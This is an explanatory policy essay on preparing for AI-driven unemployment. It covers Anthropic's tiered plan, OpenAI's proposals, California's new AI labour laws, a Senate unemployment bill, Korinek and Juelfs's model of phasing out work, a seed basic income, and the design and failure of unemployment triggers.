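Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM sat on the 1966 commission but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them. AI companies are now more willing to recommend policies on AI. In June 2026 Anthropic published a set of US policies sorted by how bad unemployment becomes. It based them on AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so they don't depend on a long-range forecast.

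| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for the industries hit hardest, monthly payments to people who have no benefits |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income or a public investment fund |

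Anthropic wants governments to prepare with better statistics on how firms use AI, a small unit to interpret them, and benefit offices that can handle a surge in claims. During the pandemic, claims overwhelmed many states' unemployment systems, which took months to introduce emergency benefit extensions.

In the first tier, the overall figures look normal, but AI is steadily reducing the value of skills that people spent years learning. The measures are meant to help people move between jobs and to give them a share of AI's gains. In the second tier, the priority is income. Anthropic proposes lengthening unemployment benefits automatically and paying people who have exhausted them, along with new entrants to the workforce who can show that they have searched for work without success. It would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm.

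The third tier is the least developed. As extensions lengthen, Anthropic would move everyone towards the same basic payment, because it is hard to justify paying people for years in proportion to a wage they no longer earn. The government would also need new revenue, since it taxes labour more heavily than capital and labour's share of income would fall. Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI as candidates but doesn't endorse any of them.

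The plan leaves a large gap between its second and third tiers. "Historical peaks" could mean the post-war record of just under 15%, set in April 2020, or the rate of about 25% reached in the 1930s. A government following this plan at 18% unemployment would have to decide which tier it was in.

### Capital accounts, wage insurance and retraining

A capital account is an investment account that the government opens and funds for a citizen. The US already funds such accounts at birth. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to automation, then to all working-age adults, and would let people withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts can now hold only index funds, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes also allowing stakes in AI companies.

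These accounts need time to grow, so they have to start before anyone can see the disruption. If the government pays $1,000 a year into an account that earns 3% above inflation, the account will hold about $3,100 after three years and $18,600 after 15. A government that waits also risks buying shares after a singularity has made them jump in value, as in Chen's model.

Depositing $1,000 a year in an account for each of the roughly 170 million people in the US labour force would cost $170 billion annually, and even 15 years of deposits would not replace one year's wages for most workers. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't compensate people who lose their jobs soon. Because the accounts take years to build up, they suit arrival in the 2040s much better than arrival in 2028.

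Wage insurance works faster. When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, it covers part of the lost pay for a limited time. Someone who goes from $50,000 a year to $40,000 might get $5,000 a year for two years, which makes it easier to accept the new job than to hold out for the old wage. A US study that Anthropic cites found that wage insurance got people back to work quickly enough to pay for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The evidence is strong enough to justify a large trial, but not to assume that a national scheme would pay for itself.

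Anthropic and Mullin broadly agree that traditional government retraining courses have had mixed results, while shorter programmes that train people for particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly. But the shorter programmes depend on employers who are hiring. Kremen notes that in the 1950s firms took on fewer apprentices when unemployment was higher. A programme that works well at 5% unemployment could therefore have few places to offer at 10%, when far more people need them.

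Anthropic has an interest in how governments prepare for automation. It sells the technology that may displace people, and a credible plan to look after them makes fast deployment easier to accept. Accounts that hold AI shares would also give millions of voters a reason to want AI companies to stay profitable. Anthropic says it is willing to help pay for the measures, and it has committed $200 million to research on such policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. It is much more specific about what to spend than about whom to tax, but it does cite studies that count against several of its own proposals.

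### Other proposals and what has become law

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, presents its proposals as preparation for superintelligence, for which it says incremental changes won't be enough. They include a public wealth fund and safety-net programmes that respond quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder also reports proposals for higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The wealth fund would pay AI's proceeds directly to citizens. *Policy Analysis*, a critique posted online, says the document removes its "own teeth" by giving no tax rates and not specifying who would set the thresholds for its automatic safety net.

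Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes several more detailed schemes from economists. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass would pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning would give people displaced by AI the kind of help that the US has given workers displaced by imports, starting at about $700 million a year and growing if necessary. The budget would have to grow a great deal, because $700 million divided among three million displaced workers is about $230 each.

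Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying taxes on tokens, the units of text that AI companies process and sell. They think such a tax could work while people are still the main consumers. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might be the only way to collect much of the gain. Anthropic says taxes of this kind deserve serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

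Unions have concentrated on rules for employers, and they have had the most success in getting laws passed. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills sponsored by the state's union federation. One stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The other makes companies disclose when AI is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, in the advance notice that state law already requires (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills because of their costs and penalties. According to Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), other new laws prevent the state university from replacing its faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human.

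These laws may protect particular jobs, but none provides an income to someone who loses one. A bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of worker, and let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Its sponsors are in the minority, and the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. In Britain, the minister Jason Stockwood has called for "some sort of UBI" (universal basic income) and lifelong retraining, and has suggested taxing technology companies to pay for a basic income, according to Fortune (2026).

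### Phasing out work

Nearly all these proposals try to keep people in work for as long as possible. Korinek and Juelfs ask when a society should stop trying. They imagine a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing and can share income equally. A person should stop working when an hour of free time is worth more to them than what they would produce in that hour is worth to everyone else. In a simplified form of their result, that happens when

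$$p_i \le \frac{v'(1)}{u'(\bar c - c_0)}$$

where $p_i$ is what person $i$ would produce by working full time, $v'(1)$ is the value of the first bit of free time they would give up, and $u'(\bar c - c_0)$ is the value of an extra dollar when everyone consumes $\bar c$ and needs $c_0$ to survive.

Suppose each doubling of consumption above subsistence is worth the same, and $v'(1)$ is 0.5. If people consume $40,000 a year above subsistence, only those who would produce more than $20,000 a year should work. If machines raise consumption above subsistence to $120,000, the cut-off rises to $60,000. Someone who produces $50,000 a year should then stop working, even though they are as productive as before.

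Korinek and Juelfs find that the first people to stop working should be those who produce little and dislike their jobs. Welfare rules that make people with low productivity work for their benefits do the opposite. People who enjoy a job enough could keep doing it even if its market wage fell to zero. Korinek and Juelfs also find that income from other sources raises wages for those who still work, because fewer people compete for jobs.

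The main objection is that work gives people more than pay. Losing a job tends to damage health and families, and widespread idleness might threaten political stability. Korinek and Juelfs accept that such effects could justify subsidising jobs for a time, but they point out that retirement, which also ends paid work, makes people happier on average. They think society could learn to view the end of work as it views retirement, though that might take a generation.

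The model gives the order in which people should stop working, but not when. Governments can't observe how productive each person is or how much they like their job, and in practice they would have to let people choose. If people stopped too early and automation then slowed, someone who left work at 30 might find it hard to return at 40. That favours paying people without conditions over discouraging anyone from working.

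### A basic income that starts small

Korinek and Juelfs don't recommend a full basic income today, because existing programmes direct money to the people who most need it. They calculated in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would take almost all federal revenue. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), which assumes that no new jobs appear, argues that whether AI profits could pay for a basic income depends on how much more productive AI is than earlier automation.

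In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a statement to the US Senate, Korinek (2023) proposed a "seed UBI" (universal basic income). The government would pay everyone a token amount now, mainly to build a system that can reach everybody, and the payment would grow automatically if AI displaced labour on a large scale. The system would also be useful in a recession or natural disaster, so the money wouldn't be wasted if a singularity never came. Korinek asked for an operational plan within 12 months.

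He and Juelfs had earlier suggested tying the payment to the part of national income that doesn't go to workers. This has an advantage over an unemployment threshold, because the payment would rise when workers' share fell, even if everyone still had a job. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether AI was the cause.

A payment tied to capital income grows too slowly. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital income ends up 81% higher than it would have been without AI, which would raise a payment of $100 a month to $181. For the payment to reach $1,000, non-labour income has to grow tenfold. Starting from a labour share of 60%, GDP would have to quadruple even if the labour share fell to zero. That would take more than eight years at 18% annual growth, while wages collapse after about three years in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario.

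Profits also tend to fall in recessions, so the payment could shrink just as people lost their jobs. A minimum payment would fix that. To offset the slow growth, the formula could pay out a larger share of non-labour income as the labour share fell, or Congress could raise the amount by law. Either way, having the payment system ready would save the most time.

### Measures that backfire if displacement lasts

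Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, because they tie income more closely to having a job. It expects to phase out some of the tools in its first two tiers if conditions move towards the third.

Tax credits for keeping staff are the clearest candidate. If AI can do the work of a $50,000 employee for $45,000, a credit of $5,000 a year keeps the employee on, which is cheap if the job will be worth having again after a difficult year or two. If the AI's price then falls to $5,000, saving the job takes a credit of $45,000. For nearly the same money, the government could give the employee an income and let them choose what to do with their time. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

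Retraining can fail in a similar way. A year spent learning a trade that AI can do two years later uses up the worker's savings and confidence as well as public money. Wage insurance is harder to classify because it pays only people who find a new job. Anthropic still keeps it in the third tier, with higher limits and longer payments. It would help people who found work, but if jobs were scarce, it would do nothing for those in the most trouble, who couldn't find any.

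Governments can give such measures an expiry date, so that keeping them requires a decision. The history of the 1962 Act suggests that this matters, because programmes that nobody has to renew tend to acquire new purposes. An expiry date matters less for longer unemployment benefits. They help whether a shock is temporary or lasting, and Anthropic cites research from the Great Recession and the pandemic in which they did little to discourage people from looking for work.

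### Setting a trigger for help

Suppose unemployment starts at 5% and rises by 0.3 percentage points a month. It passes 10% after about 17 months. If Congress waits until then to start writing a law and takes six months, unemployment rises another 1.8 points. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly three million more people out of work before the help begins.

Passing the law in advance removes most of this delay. Otherwise the government has to start earlier, at

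$$x_{\text{trigger}} = x_{\text{needed}} - gL$$

where $x_{\text{needed}}$ is the unemployment rate at which the help must be working, $g$ is the monthly rise and $L$ is the preparation time in months.

| Preparation time | Unemployment rate at which to start |
|---|---|
| None, because the law and the payment system are ready | 10% |
| 6 months | 8.2% |
| 12 months | 6.4% |
| 18 months | 4.6% |

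The unemployment rate in the last row is below the starting rate, so if modernising the states' benefit systems takes a year and a half, no unemployment trigger can start the work in time. Governments have to do it while the labour market still looks healthy. The same is true of a law that takes six months if unemployment rises by a point a month, because work on the law would have to start when unemployment is at 4%.

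In this example, unemployment would reach the Senate bill's 8.5% threshold after about 12 months. Someone laid off in the first month with 26 weeks of benefits would use them up around month seven. Unless a smaller extension covered the gap, she would then have no benefits for about five months while unemployment kept rising.

### How triggers fail

Each month's official unemployment rate comes out the following month, and a rule that averages three months of data to avoid reacting to noise adds about another month of delay. If unemployment rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, about a million more people will be out of work after a two-month delay.

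State-by-state rules are also uneven. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can respond late in one state and sooner in another. Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. AI may make the unevenness worse, because it affects particular occupations wherever they are. An accountant who lost her job in a state with a building boom could get no extension, while an accountant in a neighbouring state got one. Anthropic suggests considering an automatic trigger that is the same everywhere.

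Lower thresholds cause more false alarms. A trigger at 8.2% unemployment would have started a response to AI in the US recessions of the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, 2008–09 and 2020, none of which AI caused. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Longer benefits still go to people who have lost their jobs, whatever the reason, but a government that had rewritten its tax system in May 2020 would soon have regretted it, because US unemployment fell from almost 15% that April to below 7% by October.

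A trigger based only on job losses from AI would avoid this in principle. California's new notices will provide some data, but they cover only mass layoffs and rely on companies to judge how far AI was the cause. Much displacement involves no layoff. Kremen recounts that the management professor Walter Buckingham, at a congressional hearing on automation, described the displaced worker as "the one who is not hired". A graduate who never gets her first job does not appear in any layoff notice, and she usually lacks the earnings record needed to qualify for unemployment benefits.

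People who give up looking for work also drop out of the unemployment rate. Suppose 8.5 million of the 170 million people in the labor force are unemployed, or 5%, and AI then puts another five million out of work. If all of them keep looking, the rate rises to 7.9%. If four million give up, it rises only to 5.7%, much further from an 8.5% trigger, even though just as many people have lost their jobs.

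Pay can also fall without unemployment rising, as it does for office workers in the flexible-wage version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Anthropic would still use unemployment as the main trigger, because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It would also have governments watch wages, labor force participation and other figures.

A government could decide in advance how to respond to changes in those figures. It could extend unemployment benefits automatically when any one of several signals appears, such as a fall in the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work, because that response is easy to reverse. For new taxes or a large basic income, it could require several signals to persist for a year and then hold a vote. Congress could debate the details beforehand, so that it would later vote only on whether the evidence was strong enough.
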